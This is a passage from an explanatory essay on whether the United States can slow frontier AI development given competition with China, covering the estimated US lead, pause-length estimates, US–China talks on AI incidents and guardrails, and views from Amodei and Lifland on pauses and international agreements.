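The American government's main objection to slowing down is that China might not do the same. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

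The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. A waiting period that causes a delay of 3.5 to 5 months fits within a lead of 6 to 12 months, but the common rule in Gan's main case would lengthen the takeoff by 51 months, far more than that lead. The United States could extend its lead by restricting chip exports and preventing the theft of model weights, and security was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its next model. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower progress in America would give them less to copy. But these factors are unlikely to extend a lead of months to four years.

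China may also want to slow down, or at least to avoid an accident. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China said that both countries should keep AI under human control. These talks weaken the claim that China will refuse any limit, but neither government has announced a limit on the pace of AI development.

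In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By November, Amodei was calling a halt infeasible and undesirable, and he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that America can do this alone, because he expects learning to align superintelligent AI to take many years of slower development. If he is right, only an international agreement could provide enough time, but a domestic rule and a protected lead might be enough if researchers need only one more year.

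An international agreement would be harder to enforce than an American law. Each country would have to let inspectors near its most valuable data centres without revealing its secrets, and the United States would have to give up some of its lead. Inspectors would also have to find any large group of chips a government wanted to hide. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to persuade China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.
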